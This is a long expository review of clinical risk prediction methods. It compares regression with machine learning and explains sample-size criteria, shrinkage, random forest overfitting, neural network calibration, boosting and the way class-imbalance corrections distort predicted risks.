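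So most of the improvement over the published scores came from using the whole record. This is evidence that regression can handle a huge number of predictors, contrary to a common belief. The San Francisco development data contained only 1,816 deaths, far fewer than one per predictor, so ordinary maximum likelihood would have failed. The researchers instead stopped the fitting early, which shrinks the coefficients much as a ridge penalty does.

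Rajkomar and colleagues said their work was novel less for its accuracy than for not needing experts to pick variables. Regression on the full record doesn't need them either. The networks may still have had a small advantage, which could be worthwhile for a hospital that screens every patient, but it was far smaller than the ten points of AUROC in the main comparison.

### Seventy-one comparisons

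A single data set can favour one method by chance, so Christodoulou and colleagues collected every study they could find from January 2016 to August 2017 that had developed both a regression model and a machine learning model for the same clinical problem. They screened 927 articles and kept 71, excluding those that predicted from images or signals and those that introduced a new method.

The studies were typically small, with a median of 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and eight events per predictor. Thirty studies used single classification trees, 28 used random forests, 26 used neural networks and 24 used support vector machines. Only three of the neural network studies clearly used more than one hidden layer, so the review provides little evidence about deep learning.

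Fifty-eight of the studies gave AUROCs that allowed a comparison, and because many had tried several algorithms or outcomes, there were 282 comparisons in all. The reviewers looked for five ways in which each might be unfair:

- the validation was biased or unclear
- only one side had its predictors selected using the data
- the two sides treated continuous predictors differently
- the two sides started with different predictors
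- only one side had a correction for a rare outcome

The reviewers considered a comparison to be at low risk of bias if it had none of these problems. Before averaging the results, they converted each AUROC to its logit, because a gain of 0.02 is harder to achieve from a starting AUROC of 0.95 than from 0.70.

| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning minus regression, logit AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
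|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) |

If regression has an AUROC of 0.75, a difference of 0.34 on the logit scale puts machine learning at 0.81. This large gain appeared only where the comparison might have been unfair. Researchers had often tuned their algorithms or selected predictors using all the data, including the patients they later used to test the model. This can inflate the AUROC of a flexible algorithm more than that of a regression, which probably explains part of the gap.

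The review's title slightly overstates its results. If regression has an AUC of 0.75, the confidence interval for machine learning in the fair comparisons runs from 0.71 to 0.78. The top of that interval would be a gain of 0.03, as large as that from many good new markers. The average also includes single trees, which did worse than every other kind of machine learning, so the remaining methods probably did slightly better than the average suggests.

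Fifty-six of the 71 studies (79%) did not address calibration at all, and only one used a decision curve. In 21 studies, researchers also damaged calibration by correcting for a rare outcome, typically by resampling the patients until about half had the event. If 18% of patients have the event, as in the median study, full balancing multiplies the predicted odds by about 4.6, and a patient with a true risk of 20% gets a predicted risk of 53%. The AUROC may hardly change, so readers of these studies would not have noticed the problem.

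### Objections to the review

Someone who favours machine learning could object that the review tested it on the wrong problems. Eight events per predictor is too few even for regression by van der Ploeg's standard, and an algorithm can find little in 19 variables that doctors have already picked. Christodoulou and colleagues acknowledge the small samples, but answer that seven of their studies had more than 100 predictors. Those studies provided 23 comparisons, with a median AUROC difference of −0.005. All 23 were at high risk of bias, so they are poor evidence, but bias in this review mostly favoured machine learning, and these comparisons still showed no advantage for it.

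Poor tuning is a more serious concern. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines have settings that control how closely they fit the data, and for the most common algorithms at least half of the studies did not clearly explain how these settings were chosen. The regression models were built with no more care. Only seven studies checked for nonlinear effects, 20 cut some or all continuous predictors into categories, which discards information, and 63 did not mention interactions. More care would have improved both kinds of model, and the review cannot show which would have improved more. Christodoulou and colleagues recommend that researchers settle this by varying the sample size, the predictors and the tuning on the same data sets.

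Counting the lasso and ridge regression as regression is easier to defend, because these methods include curves or interactions only if the analyst specifies them. In any case, only 15 of the 71 studies used them. Van Calster, Ma and colleagues (2019) published the review's data and code, so a critic who prefers another definition can repeat the analysis.

### Where flexible models have won

Flexible models have outperformed regression in some comparisons on hospital data. *Dynamic Predictions of Postoperative Complications from Explainable, Uncertainty-Aware, and Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compared neural networks with regression for predicting nine outcomes in surgical patients, such as a long stay in intensive care. The networks used minute-by-minute vital signs from the operation, while the regressions used summary statistics. With these intraoperative data alone, the networks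 had significantly higher AUROCs for seven of the nine outcomes. The margin for long intensive care stays was small, at 0.89 against 0.87.

The networks also performed better when predicting all nine outcomes before surgery, when both kinds of model had the same fixed list of predictors, so access to the raw signals cannot fully explain their advantage. They may have captured interactions between predictors or benefited from being trained on several outcomes together, since a patient who needs a ventilator for a long time is also likely to stay in intensive care.

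On ordinary tables of data, the strongest rivals to regression are often groups of decision trees rather than neural networks. Steinberg and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which random forests and gradient boosted trees consistently beat neural networks on a range of clinical outcomes. Boosting fits small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. A 2016 study by Churpek and colleagues, covering wards in several hospitals, found that machine learning could predict patients' deterioration better than regression. The 2026 study described below cites it and adds that the margin was often modest. Machine learning researchers have also become more cautious. *Attention-based neural networks for clinical prediction modelling on electronic health records* (Fridgeirsson, Sontag and Rijnbeek, 2023) starts from the observation that deep learning has struggled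 on structured data.

Regression usually loses the order and timing of events, because an analyst who wants to use a year of blood tests has to reduce them to an average, a maximum or a trend. Suttaket and colleagues extended logistic regression to handle sequences and learn patterns in them, such as one abnormal result followed some time later by another. Their model predicted better than the existing methods they tried on four medical tasks, but they were testing their own method and had a strong incentive to tune it well.

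### Half a million older patients in Britain

Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, tested whether timing helps, using a dataset large enough to avoid the usual complaint about small samples. They used the general practice records of people aged 65 or over in the UK to predict emergency hospital admission within a year. The development data covered 570,125 people, about 20% of whom were admitted, and the test data covered another 63,347.

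A lasso regression and a random forest used 1,011 predictors, nearly all yes-or-no entries for a condition, a type of medicine or a demographic group. There were about 114,000 admissions, or over 100 events per predictor. A neural network also received the date of each event in the records. The slopes and expected calibration errors (ECE) below come from the test data, after Platt scaling.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, test data | Calibration slope | ECE |
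|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.705 | 0.733 | 0.817 | 0.013 |
| Random forest | 0.734 | 0.710 | 0.759 | 0.009 |
| Neural network | 0.712 | 0.702 | 0.391 | 0.008 |

Aslam and colleagues conclude that the lasso is the best model for doctors to use. It had the highest AUROC and the calibration slope closest to 1 on the test data, but in cross-validation it came last and the forest came first. The AUROCs varied by less than 0.005 between folds, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. The researchers gave extra weight to the rarer outcome in the final lasso and forest but not in the cross-validated ones. With this many events, however, weighting would not normally change a lasso's ranking of patients much.

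Another result suggests a fault in the forest's test predictions. Its AUROC was below 0.5, worse than guessing, in 42% of general practices. Aslam and colleagues attribute this to the small number of patients in each practice, around 40. But if the forest's true AUROC is 0.71, chance would produce a value below 0.5 in only about 3% of practices that size. Very small practices would raise that figure somewhat, but hardly to 42%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the forest's worse performance in this study is weak evidence against the method in general.

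The calibration results are also puzzling. Aslam and colleagues describe the lasso as the only model that doctors could use without recalibration, but its slope of 0.817 was measured after recalibration. Before that, all three models overestimated risk, because giving the 20% of people with the outcome the same total weight as the other 80% multiplies the odds by four. Recalibration by Platt scaling should have brought the slopes close to 1, because the researchers fitted it to a separate fifth of the development data, more than 100,000 people. The lasso also had the highest ECE of the three, though an average error of about one percentage point is small for any of them.

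The neural network had access to the timing of events and made some use of it, as its AUROC fell when Aslam and colleagues shuffled the order of each patient's events. But they suggest that the risk of admission over a whole year depends mostly on which conditions and medicines a patient has, which the simpler models already included. The network was also hard to train. Its predictions for patients outside the training set were best after the first of up to ten passes through the data. The researchers tried only two starting values for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network.

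The network's design may not have suited British records either. General practitioners often record a chronic condition only once, when they diagnose it. The network gave less weight to older events, so a serious disease diagnosed ten years earlier may have counted for less than a minor complaint from the previous month.

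## How many patients a model needs, 2016 to 2026

By 2016 three well-known simulation studies had reached different conclusions about the rule of ten events per variable. Peduzzi and colleagues supported it, *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable* found it too strict, and Courvoisier and colleagues found substantial problems even above ten. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, simulated 10,000 data sets in each of 465 scenarios to find out why the conclusions differed.

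Some of the disagreement among the earlier teams came from software settings, because none of them had dealt adequately with separation. Separation occurs when the predictors divide the outcomes perfectly, and ordinary logistic regression then returns an arbitrary, very large coefficient. In one scenario, each data set had eight patients, four of them with the event, and a single predictor with a true coefficient of 1.39. The average estimate was too high by 0.19, 0.57 or 41.3, depending on how the researchers detected and discarded separated data sets. With Firth regression, which can use every data set, the average was off by only 0.01.

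Even where separation almost never occurred, the errors in the coefficients depended on more than events per variable. When van Smeden and colleagues added patients without the event, the errors shrank although events per variable stayed the same. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016), in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, also rejected a simple link with events per variable. They resampled more than two million general practice records, focusing on yes-or-no predictors present in few patients.

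### What determines the error

Neither result says much about predicted risks. van Smeden, Moons and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models*, therefore simulated 4,032 scenarios, with 5,000 data sets in each, and compared every model's predictions with the patients' true risks. They then asked how much of the variation between scenarios different facts about the data could explain. These are the results for ordinary logistic regression:

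| Measure in new patients | Events per variable alone | Patients, event rate and number of predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of predicted risks | 36% | 99% |
| Loss of AUROC | 63% | 70% |
| Calibration slope | 62% | 69% |

For the average absolute error, their fitted equation amounts to:

average error ≈ 0.62 × patients^−0.53 × event rate^0.31 × predictors^0.48

With eight predictors, the rule of ten events per variable requires 80 events. If half the patients have the event, that means 160 patients, and the average error in predicted risk is about 9 percentage points. If one in 16 has it, that means 1,280 patients, and the average error is about 1.6 points.

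This comparison makes the rule look slightly worse than it is. An error of 1.6 points is about a quarter of an average risk of 6%, while 9 points is less than a fifth of 50%, so the rare-event model is arguably worse. The three facts also predict the calibration slope only slightly better than events per variable does. Both leave out how strongly the predictors are related to the event. When van Smeden and colleagues added the true AUROC and a few less important features of the data, they explained 85% of the variation in the slope.

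### Riley's four criteria

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, built the strength of the predictors into a formula. It starts from van Houwelingen and le Cessie's shrinkage factor, S = (χ² − p)/χ², where p is the number of candidate parameters. Before the study, nobody knows χ². But it is tied to the Cox–Snell R², a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes the model explains:

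apparent R² = 1 − e^(−χ²/n), and therefore χ² = −n × ln(1 − apparent R²)

Putting this into the shrinkage factor and solving for the number of patients, n, gives:

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − apparent R²))

The apparent R² comes from the development data, so overfitting inflates it. The R² to expect in new patients is roughly S times as large, which means that the apparent value is R²/S:

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

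Riley and colleagues recommend an S of at least 0.9, so that the model needs no more than 10% shrinkage. With 20 parameters and an R² of 0.1:

n = 20 / (−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.1/0.9)) = 20 / (−0.1 × −0.1178) = 1,698

If 10% of patients have the event, a sample of 1,700 contains 170 events, or 8.5 per parameter, slightly fewer than the old rule requires. At an event rate of 30%, the same sample contains 25.5 events per parameter. The number of events needed per parameter also depends heavily on R². At a 10% event rate, an R² of 0.2 would require about 800 patients (4 events per parameter), and an R² of 0.05 about 3,500 (17.5 per parameter).

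Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, combine this with three other criteria, and the developer needs enough patients to satisfy all four. For the same model at a 10% event rate, they are:

| Criterion | Patients |
|---|---|
| Estimate the overall event rate to within 5 percentage points | 139 |
| Keep the average error of predicted risks to 5 percentage points | about 520 |
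| Need no more than 10% shrinkage | 1,698 |
| Keep optimism in Nagelkerke's R² to 0.05 | about 780 |

Nagelkerke's R² is the Cox–Snell R² divided by its maximum possible value. For a yes-or-no outcome, that maximum is well below 1. It is 0.48 when 10% of patients have the event and 0.11 when 1% do. A margin of five percentage points is much too loose for rare events. If 5% of patients have the event, 73 patients satisfy the first criterion, but only three or four of them would have the event.

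R² is hard to guess in advance. Riley and colleagues use the example of a new model for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that affects about 5% of the women in their example. An existing model had an AUROC of 0.71. For a new one with 30 candidate parameters, they "conservatively" assume an R² of 0.05 and calculate that the study needs 5,249 women. But if the linear predictor is normally distributed in women with and without the condition, an R² of 0.05 implies an AUROC of about 0.77. If the new predictors added nothing, R² would be about 0.028 and the study would need about 9,400 women. Adding a good marker often raises the AUROC by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the assumption looks optimistic.

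Researchers can also report the calculation without applying it properly. *Nutritional risk and cancer pain as determinants of radiotherapy-induced severe lymphocytopenia* reports a model developed on 97 patients, 41 of whom had the event. That is 13.7 events per variable, which meets the old rule, and the investigators report a minimum of 119 patients from Riley's method. But they counted only the three predictors in the final model, and their reported inputs do not produce 119. With an R² of 0.1 and an S of 0.9, three parameters require 255 patients, and estimating an event rate of 42% to within five points requires about 375. Each additional candidate parameter would add 85 patients to the 255.

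### Shrinkage when there are too few patients

Some methodologists had suggested that ridge regression or the lasso could control overfitting in small samples, even with as few as 2.5 events per variable. Van Calster and colleagues tested this in 2020 using 1,000 data sets in each of 60 scenarios, and measured every model's calibration slope in a million simulated patients.

The table shows the typical distance of the slope from 1 on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 means the slope is wrong by a factor of two. There were five uncorrelated predictors, and half the patients had the event.

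| Method | 30 patients | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Uniform shrinkage, by bootstrap | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Firth | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Ridge | 2.23 | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Lasso | 4.05 | 2.91 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

With 100 or more patients, every shrinkage method did better than ordinary regression. Ridge and the lasso did worse than ordinary regression with only 30 or 50 patients, probably because they sometimes shrank the coefficients almost to zero, which makes the calibration slope very large. Both methods did better when the predictors were correlated.

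*Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2021) found much the same with 20 predictors, 15 of which were noise. They simulated 500 data sets at each of ten sizes, from 100 to 1,000 patients. In the smallest samples, some methods gave calibration slopes from about 0 to 5. In large samples, the slopes mostly fell between about 0.8 and 1.2.

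However, the analyst has to estimate the amount of shrinkage from the same few patients. In the earlier model with 12 predictors, 625 patients and an expected χ² of 60, χ² has a standard deviation of about 15 between samples, so the estimated shrinkage factor varies too. The last column below shows the range that would contain this estimate in roughly two thirds of samples.

| Patients | Expected χ² | Shrinkage needed on average | Shrinkage estimated |
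|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.63 |
| 625 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| 2,500 | 204 | 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.95 |

The estimate of how much shrinkage a model needs is precise only when the model hardly needs any. In most of their scenarios, Van Calster and colleagues also found that datasets needing more shrinkage tended to get lower estimates of it. This negative correlation had surprised Van Houwelingen, and it appeared with ridge and the lasso as well as with uniform shrinkage. Firth regression was the exception, with a positive correlation and very steady results, although it shrinks only a little. Its penalty is fixed in advance rather than estimated, which is good evidence that estimation causes the problem in the other methods.

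Shrinkage still usually helps. In van Smeden and colleagues' 2019 simulations, ridge regression had the smallest prediction errors of all the methods, even though its predicted risks were usually too close to the average. For 400 patients, eight predictors and a 25% event rate, their equations give a typical error of 5.3 percentage points with ridge and 6.5 without shrinkage. But a developer cannot count on shrinkage to make up for a small sample in any particular data set. Van Calster and colleagues advise that when the sample is too small, it may be better to use fewer predictors or not to develop a model.

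### How far one patient's risk can move

An average error can hide large errors for individuals. Riley and colleagues (2021) show this with a model that predicts patients' blood pressure a year later from seven predictors. When the model was fitted to 262 patients, its estimated shrinkage factor was 0.94 (95% interval 0.77 to 1.18). Predictions for seven patients differed by more than 10 mmHg depending on which end of the interval was used. When the model was fitted to a random 50 of those patients, the estimated factor was 0.78 (0.43 to 1.21). Predictions for ten patients then differed by more than 10 mmHg between the two ends, and for three of them by more than 15 mmHg.

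Uncertain shrinkage is only one source of this instability. In 2023 Riley and Collins proposed a general check for it. The analyst draws, say, 1,000 bootstrap samples, repeats the whole model-building process in each, and uses all 1,000 models to predict every original patient's risk. Plotting these predictions against those of the original model shows how much a patient's predicted risk depends on which patients happened to be in the development data.

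For a simple regression we can work out the answer without a computer. In the 12-predictor model, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.1. For a typical patient, these errors and the uncertainty in the constant add up to a standard error of about 0.36 on the logit scale. If the patient's predicted risk is 20%:

logit(0.20) ± 1.96 × 0.36 = −2.09 to −0.68, or a risk of 11% to 34%

The model has slightly more than ten events per variable. With about 1,400 patients, it would need only 10% shrinkage, the most Riley's criterion allows, but the interval would still be 14–29%. Narrowing it to 15–25% would take about 3,100 patients.

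A single decision tree fitted to the same 625 patients would be less stable. If its final groups have 25 patients each, the observed rate in a group with a true risk of 20% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the predicted risk could easily be anywhere from 4% to 36%. This range doesn't include the added variation from the splits, which would differ between samples. A random forest is more stable than a single tree because it averages hundreds of them.

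Riley, Collins and colleagues, in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, adapt this kind of calculation to plan studies of survival times. Fisher's information, which determines the standard errors, equals the number of patients multiplied by the average information from one patient. A developer who can estimate that average from earlier data can calculate how wide each patient's interval would be at any sample size, and can check whether the intervals are much wider for some groups, as they tend to be for people whose characteristics are unusual in the data.

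How much instability matters depends on the decision. If the threshold for treatment is 5%, a patient whose risk is between 11% and 34% should be treated anyway. If the threshold is 20%, whether that patient is treated depends largely on which sample was used to develop the model. Under decision theory, the doctor should still act on the best available estimate, and a model with wide intervals may do better on average than treating everyone or nobody. But a patient who hears "20%" will probably assume the figure is more exact than it is.

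### Patients for external validation

Testing a model takes fewer assumptions than developing one, but often not fewer patients. The usual advice, as in the checklist *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, was to have at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it. At a 10% event rate, chance alone can then move the number of events by about 19% in either direction:

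1.96 × √(0.9/100) = 0.19

A test that size could easily miss a model whose predicted risks are 15% too high on average. The calibration slope is even harder to estimate. For a correct model with the same spread of risks as the 12-predictor example and a 20% event rate, a test on 625 patients estimates the slope to within about 0.28. Estimating it to within 0.2 takes about 1,250 patients, and to within 0.1 takes 5,000, of whom 1,000 would have the event.

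Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, calculate the required sample size separately for calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Their example is a model that predicts the failure of mechanical heart valves, which happens to 1.8% of patients. Precise estimates of calibration and discrimination require 9,835 patients, of whom 177 would have the event. The calibration slope requires the largest sample, and Riley and colleagues expect that it usually will. For net benefit at a risk threshold of 8%, 6,443 patients are enough. The older rule of at least 100 events would have called for about 5,600.

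These calculations use only the predicted risks and the outcomes, so they work just as well for a neural network as for a regression.

### When nobody can count the parameters

Sample-size formulas for model development are less useful for flexible models because they require p, the number of candidate predictor parameters, which has no obvious value for a random forest. Riley and colleagues (2020) argue that p is usually far higher than for a regression on the same predictors, since the algorithm tests many interactions and cut-points. The regression formula therefore gives a minimum at best, and simulations by van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the true requirement could be more than ten times as high.

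A developer can measure overfitting instead of predicting it. The developer draws samples of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on from a large existing data set of similar patients, fits the algorithm to each, repeating all the tuning, and finds the sample size at which the calibration slope and AUROC in other patients level off. If no such data set exists before the study begins, the developer can simulate patients, but the result then depends on the assumed relationship between predictors and outcome, as it did for van der Ploeg and colleagues.

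*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of prediction studies, lists sample-size guidance for both regression and machine learning among the important recent advances. The bootstrap check for instability doesn't require a parameter count. The developer only has to be able to rerun the entire model-building process, which is easy for a random forest on a few thousand patients but can take a great deal of computing for a large neural network.

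## How flexible models overfit, 2017 to 2026

In regression, a large gap between performance in the development data and in new patients is a warning. Random forests often show a very large gap and still predict well in new patients. In *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) tried to explain an example from their own work on distinguishing five kinds of ovarian tumour. They measured discrimination as the chance that a model, given data on one woman with each kind of tumour, correctly identifies the woman with a particular kind. Guessing would score 0.20. In the development data, the forest scored 0.93 and the other models scored between 0.47 and 0.70. In 3,199 new patients, the forest scored only 0.54, but it was still among the best because the others scored between 0.41 and 0.55.

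### Why a forest ranks its own data perfectly

The software grows each tree on a bootstrap sample, which includes about 63% of the patients. Many programs by default keep splitting until the patients in each final group have the same outcome or are too few to divide. If a tree's sample included a particular patient, that patient ends up in a group with their own outcome, and the tree gives them a risk of 100% or 0%. The other 37% of trees have to rely on similar patients. For a patient with a true risk of 20%, the average over all the trees is roughly:

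with the event: (0.63 × 1) + (0.37 × 0.2) = 0.70

without the event: (0.63 × 0) + (0.37 × 0.2) = 0.07

Patients with the event get predicted risks of at least 63% and patients without it get at most 37%, whatever their true risks are. The AUROC in the development data is therefore 1, even if every predictor is random noise. A new patient was in none of the samples, so every tree bases its prediction on similar patients, and the predicted risk is near 20%.

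The development AUROC of a fully grown forest therefore gives almost no information about its performance. Out-of-bag predictions give a better figure, since they average each patient's risk over only the trees that did not use that patient. *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting* reports a forest with an AUROC of 0.94 in the development data and 0.60 out-of-bag. Barreñada and colleagues cite published studies that call a forest excellent based on its development AUROC alone.

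### Peaks of risk around single patients

To examine how a random forest predicts risk, Barreñada and colleagues drew maps of its predictions and those of a regression model. For the ovarian tumours, the maps plotted age against the blood marker CA-125, with the other predictors held fixed. Risk changed smoothly on the regression model's map. The forest's map had a peak wherever a woman in the development data had the type of cancer in question. Where many such women were close together, the peaks merged into a broad area of raised risk, which a model should find. Isolated cases also produced peaks, but in the test data the cancers outside the main cluster were in different places.

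An isolated peak usually does little harm if it is narrow, because few new patients fall within it. The researchers repeated the exercise for head injuries and strokes, using the same measure of discrimination.

| Data | Guessing | Forest: development, test | Regression: development, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumour, five types | 0.20 | 0.97, 0.56 | 0.52, 0.52 |
| Head injury, three outcomes | 0.33 | 0.96, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.60 |
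| Stroke, four types | 0.25 | 0.89, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.41 |

The random forest performed better than regression on the first data set and worse on the other two. No one could have predicted from its development figures where it would do better.

Barreñada and colleagues then simulated 192 scenarios with 1,000 development sets each. The sets had 200 or 4,000 patients, 20% of whom had the event, and the true model was always a logistic equation. The smallest group a tree could form was either 2 or 20 patients. In most scenarios the typical development AUROC was at least 0.97. The exceptions had only yes-or-no predictors, and had either four predictors or a minimum group of 20 patients. Four yes-or-no predictors make only 16 combinations, so a tree cannot separate every patient from the rest.

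In new patients, the forests' AUROC was typically 0.025 below that of the true model, and at worst 0.13 below. The typical loss was 0.036 where the development AUROC was nearly perfect and 0.013 elsewhere. So the forests also overfit in the ordinary sense, but much less than the development figures suggest.

Calibration was less predictable. In the development data the slope was always above 1, and it once reached 19.4 because all the patients with a predicted risk of 70% had had the event. In new patients the typical slope ranged from 0.45 to 2.34 across scenarios and was almost unrelated to the development slope. More data did not bring it to 1. In scenarios where forests fitted to 200 patients had a slope above 1, forests fitted to 4,000 had a higher one. The slope for logistic regression would approach 1 with more data in these simulations, since its equation has the right form, but a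 forest's risks are averages of local proportions and the method does not correct their spread.

Larger final groups generally improved the AUROC, which goes against the common advice to grow trees fully. When the researchers tuned the minimum group size by log score in their three real data sets, the best values were 8, 261 and 591 patients, so no single default would suit all three.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

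Other models besides random forests can fit their development data perfectly and still predict well in new data. Theorists call this benign overfitting. In a related pattern called double descent, the error in new data falls as a model gets more flexible, then rises, then falls again once the model has more than enough flexibility to fit the development data exactly.

An example with ten patients shows both. Each patient has a true risk of 30%, and three of them have the event. An analyst fits a linear regression to the outcomes, coded 0 and 1, using a constant and some columns of random noise as predictors. With nine or more noise columns, the equation can reproduce all ten outcomes exactly. If many sets of coefficients do this, the software picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, excluding the constant. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error of the predictions for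 new patients, whose true risk is also 30%.

| Noise columns | Fits the ten outcomes exactly | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 |
| 2 | No | 29 |
| 5 | No | 65 |
| 9 | Yes | no finite value |
| 20 | Yes | 48 |
| 100 | Yes | 16 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 5 |

With nine columns, only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and it often contains huge numbers. With 1,000 columns, the model fits each patient through a thousand tiny adjustments that match that patient's noise. These mostly cancel out in a new patient, just as an isolated peak in a random forest's predictions affects few new patients. The error doesn't fall at first in this example, because there is nothing real to learn. The model with no noise columns is still the best, so the second descent is not a reason to add noise.

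The predicted risks in this example are good because the model minimizes squared error. Suppose instead that the analyst fits a logistic regression to the same 1,000 columns with a ridge penalty, then gradually weakens the penalty. The fit to the ten patients improves as before, but a perfect fit requires infinitely large logits, and the predicted risks for new patients change too.

| Fitted risk of the three with the event | Typical risk given to a new patient |
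|---|---|
| 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 3% |

The predicted risks for new patients drift towards 0% because most of the ten patients did not have the event. An analyst who only classifies patients at a threshold of 50% would see no problem, because the model predicts "no event" for practically everyone and is wrong for 30% of them, the lowest error rate achievable. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) describes a simulated forest that also had a perfect error rate and "catastrophically poor" probabilities. A result showing that overfitting is benign for classification error therefore does not guarantee that predicted risks are accurate.

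Researchers disagree about whether double descent occurs in random forests. ProgLearn's *Double-descent phenomena on Random Forest* gives an example in which forests of deep trees show it, but Barreñada and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Buschjäger and Morik deny that forests show it. The question is difficult partly because it is unclear what counts as flexibility. Adding deep trees to a forest mostly smooths its predictions, whereas adding columns to a regression lets it fit the training data more closely.

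### Overconfident neural networks

Developers usually train neural networks by log score, so the same drift can occur. Once a network classifies every development case correctly, it can still lower its log score by making its logits larger in magnitude. Doubling the logit turns a probability of 90% into 98.8%, which improves the score for a correctly classified case but makes it much worse for a similar new case with the opposite outcome.

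In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a small image-recognition network of a 1990s design was fairly well calibrated, while a deep modern one was more accurate but assigned probabilities that were much too high to its predicted classes. Calibration worsened with greater depth, greater width and weaker penalties on the coefficients. During training, the error rate on new images could keep falling after the log score had begun to worsen. Temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration.

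Their result describes the networks of that time, though it is often quoted as a fact about neural networks in general. Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the most recent image models were among the best calibrated, particularly those that did not use convolutions, the sliding filters that older networks relied on. Size and pretraining did not fully explain the improvement. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, can bring overconfidence back. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, cite one study from 2023 in which fine-tuning damaged the calibration of language models, and another in which confidence rose throughout fine-tuning whether or not the answers were right.

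Most of this evidence comes from tasks where nearly every case has a clear right answer, and from measures of confidence in the most likely answer. Networks that predict medical events from tabular data have given mixed results. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, trained one on a survey of 253,680 Americans to predict who reported having diabetes, and its calibration slope in held-out data was 0.91. The network that Aslam and colleagues trained on British general practice records had a slope of only 0.39 and seems to have overfitted quickly.

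### Boosting and its settings

Boosted trees can become overconfident in a similar way. Boosting adds its trees up on the logit scale instead of averaging them as a forest does, and each new tree moves the development patients' predicted risks closer to their outcomes. Suppose a final group contains only patients with the event, all with a current predicted risk of p. In the standard algorithm, the next tree raises their logit by 1/p times the learning rate, which is often set to 0.1. Because 1/p is at least 1, the logit then rises by at least 0.1 in every round in which these patients stay together. After 100 such rounds, a predicted risk that started at 20% is above 99.9%.

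Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared boosting with forests on five public data sets, one of them medical. The forests' expected calibration error fell from 0.062 with 5 trees to 0.024 with 300, while boosting's rose from 0.061 after 10 rounds to 0.125 after 500. Liu concludes that poor calibration is inherent to boosting, but overfitting would also make the error grow with the number of rounds, and a developer can stop earlier. Andersen and colleagues fitted five boosted models to medical data without correcting for rare events, and the models' calibration slopes in held-out data ranged from 0.87 to 1.19.

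The number of boosting rounds, the learning rate and the depth of the trees all affect how widely the predicted risks spread. Tuning them by AUROC can miss excessive spread altogether, whereas the log score and the Brier score penalize it. The search for these settings also has to be part of internal validation, as does the choice of λ in ridge regression.

### Why balancing a rare event inflates every risk

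Many developers change the event rate before fitting by balancing the development data until half the patients have the event. They do this because, if only 1% of patients have the event, a good model may give nobody a risk above 50%, so it finds no cases at that threshold. Random undersampling discards patients without the event, and random oversampling copies patients with it. SMOTE creates artificial patients with the event by choosing points between real ones, which can produce impossible values, such as 0.4 for a smoking variable coded as 0 or 1.

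The effect on predicted risks follows from counting. Let π be the event rate, and suppose the developer keeps every patient with the event but only a proportion k of the others. Among patients with any given set of predictor values, the number with the event stays the same and the number without it is multiplied by k, so the odds are divided by k. For a balanced data set, π has to equal k(1 − π), which makes k equal to π/(1 − π). Therefore:

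odds in balanced data = true odds × (1 − π)/π

logit in balanced data = true logit − logit(π)

Copying patients with the event, or giving them more weight in a regression, has the same effect. At an event rate of 10%, balancing the two groups multiplies the predicted odds by nine, so a true risk of 5% becomes 32%, and 30% becomes 79%. In new patients, the calibration intercept should be logit(π), where π is the event rate, because adding this to the predicted log odds corrects the risks.

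van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated 24 scenarios for ordinary and ridge logistic regression, with 2,500 or 5,000 development patients and 3 to 24 predictors. Their results agree well with the formula.

| Event rate | logit(π) | Typical intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
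| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

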